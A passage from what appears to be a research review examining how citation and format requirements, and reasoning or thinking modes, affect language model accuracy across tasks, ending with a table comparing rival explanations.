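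A requirement can also help by preventing a model from answering without reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, guessed without reasoning in 16% of its plain answers to logic puzzles. A form with a field for reasoning stopped this and raised its score. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers excluded those guesses. Requiring citations could have the same effect on a model that would otherwise skip its reasoning.

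But then models that already reason at length should gain least from citing, and the Qwen Thinking models' results on video suggest the reverse may be true. The format studies explain part of the difference between these models and their Instruct counterparts. Asking for a format changed the open models' average scores on each task by between −11 and +3 points without thinking, and by between −3 and +8 points with it. Format requirements do less harm when a model has settled on an answer before it starts the visible text. This could explain why Thinking models avoid a loss when they cite, but not why they would gain.

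### Step-by-step reasoning on easy questions

If citing evidence changes answers by making the model reason more, its effect should vary across tasks as the effect of reasoning does. Some well-known results suggest that reasoning hurts on easy questions and helps on harder ones.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's thinking model R1 with its ordinary model V3. On the easiest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better. The thinking models often found the solution to easy puzzles early, then explored wrong ones. Thinking helped at medium difficulty, but all of these early-2025 models failed at the highest levels.

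*Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar trend for sentiment analysis, where thinking lowered scores by up to 19.9 points when the choice was only positive or negative and raised them by up to 16 points with 27 emotions. The loss comes from comparing two different models, R1 and V3, and it vanished when both received examples. Seven other models in the study allow a fairer test because their thinking can be switched on and off. Without examples, thinking raised their average score by 0.5 points with either two or five classes and by 4.3 points with 27.

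Wan and colleagues ran a comparable test while building their automatic grader. Five models made a simple judgment about each of 580 sentences, deciding whether it made a claim that someone could check against the video. Asking the models to reason first lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 11 points for three of them and raised it by more than 2 points for the other two. When the prompt also required JSON with the reasoning before the verdict, four of the five did better than with free reasoning.

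Results from other studies conflict on questions that depend on recall. Wani and colleagues compared thinking and ordinary models on seven benchmarks and found that thinking improved scores enough to justify the extra tokens on competition math and programming, but did so much less on tests of knowledge. Their measure divides the points gained by the factor by which tokens increased, so a model that gains 4 points by writing ten times as much scores 0.4. Thinking can therefore improve accuracy on a task and still score low on this measure.

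They argue that thinking can't reliably recover facts a model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking often recovers facts the model has stored but wouldn't otherwise produce. They also compared simple questions with those labeled as needing several steps or reasoning, and found no evidence that the complex ones benefited more. Only about a tenth of their questions had more than one step, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

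Reasoning tends to help more when one step depends on another, but researchers who switch thinking on and off in the same model rarely find that it clearly hurts performance on simple tasks. If the only effect of citing is to prompt more reasoning, recognition scores should stay about the same.

A loss on recognition together with a gain on reasoning would need two causes at once. For example, citing might lower scores by 2 points on every task, while the extra reasoning it prompts adds nothing on look-up questions and 5 points on multi-step ones. The net effect would be −2 on look-up questions and +3 on multi-step ones. Wan and colleagues propose roughly this explanation. It is coherent, but it implies that the gain will grow with the number of steps, and the gain did not do so consistently in the multi-hop tests. If the loss from citing also rises with difficulty, as the loss from requiring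 JSON seems to, it could cancel the gain.

The table lists each explanation with its predictions. The last column lists the rival explanations that no experiment with citations has yet distinguished from it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How the evidence fits | Not yet separated from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing is a second task | Weak models lose most, especially on hard questions, even with no token limit | Fits GPT-4o-mini's loss with JSON and the largest losses on video | Unfamiliar format, token limit |
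| The format is unfamiliar | Training removes the loss, whatever the task | Fits *LongCite*'s training results | Second task |
| Citations use up tokens | A higher limit removes the loss | True of Haiku with JSON, untested with citations | Second task, restricted reasoning |
| Fixed structure restricts reasoning | Programs and rigid forms do harm, but citations in running text do little | Fits programs and data fields | Token limit |
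| The model finds evidence first | The best citers gain most | Doesn't fit the video results | Tracking coverage, more writing |
| Numbers show what the answer has covered | Gains are largest on summaries and vanish with random labels | Trained models gained most on summaries, but no one has tried random labels | Finding evidence first |
| The model writes more reasoning | Uncited reasoning helps as much, and thinking models gain least | Fits ChatGPT on multi-hop questions but not the Qwen Thinking models | Finding evidence first |
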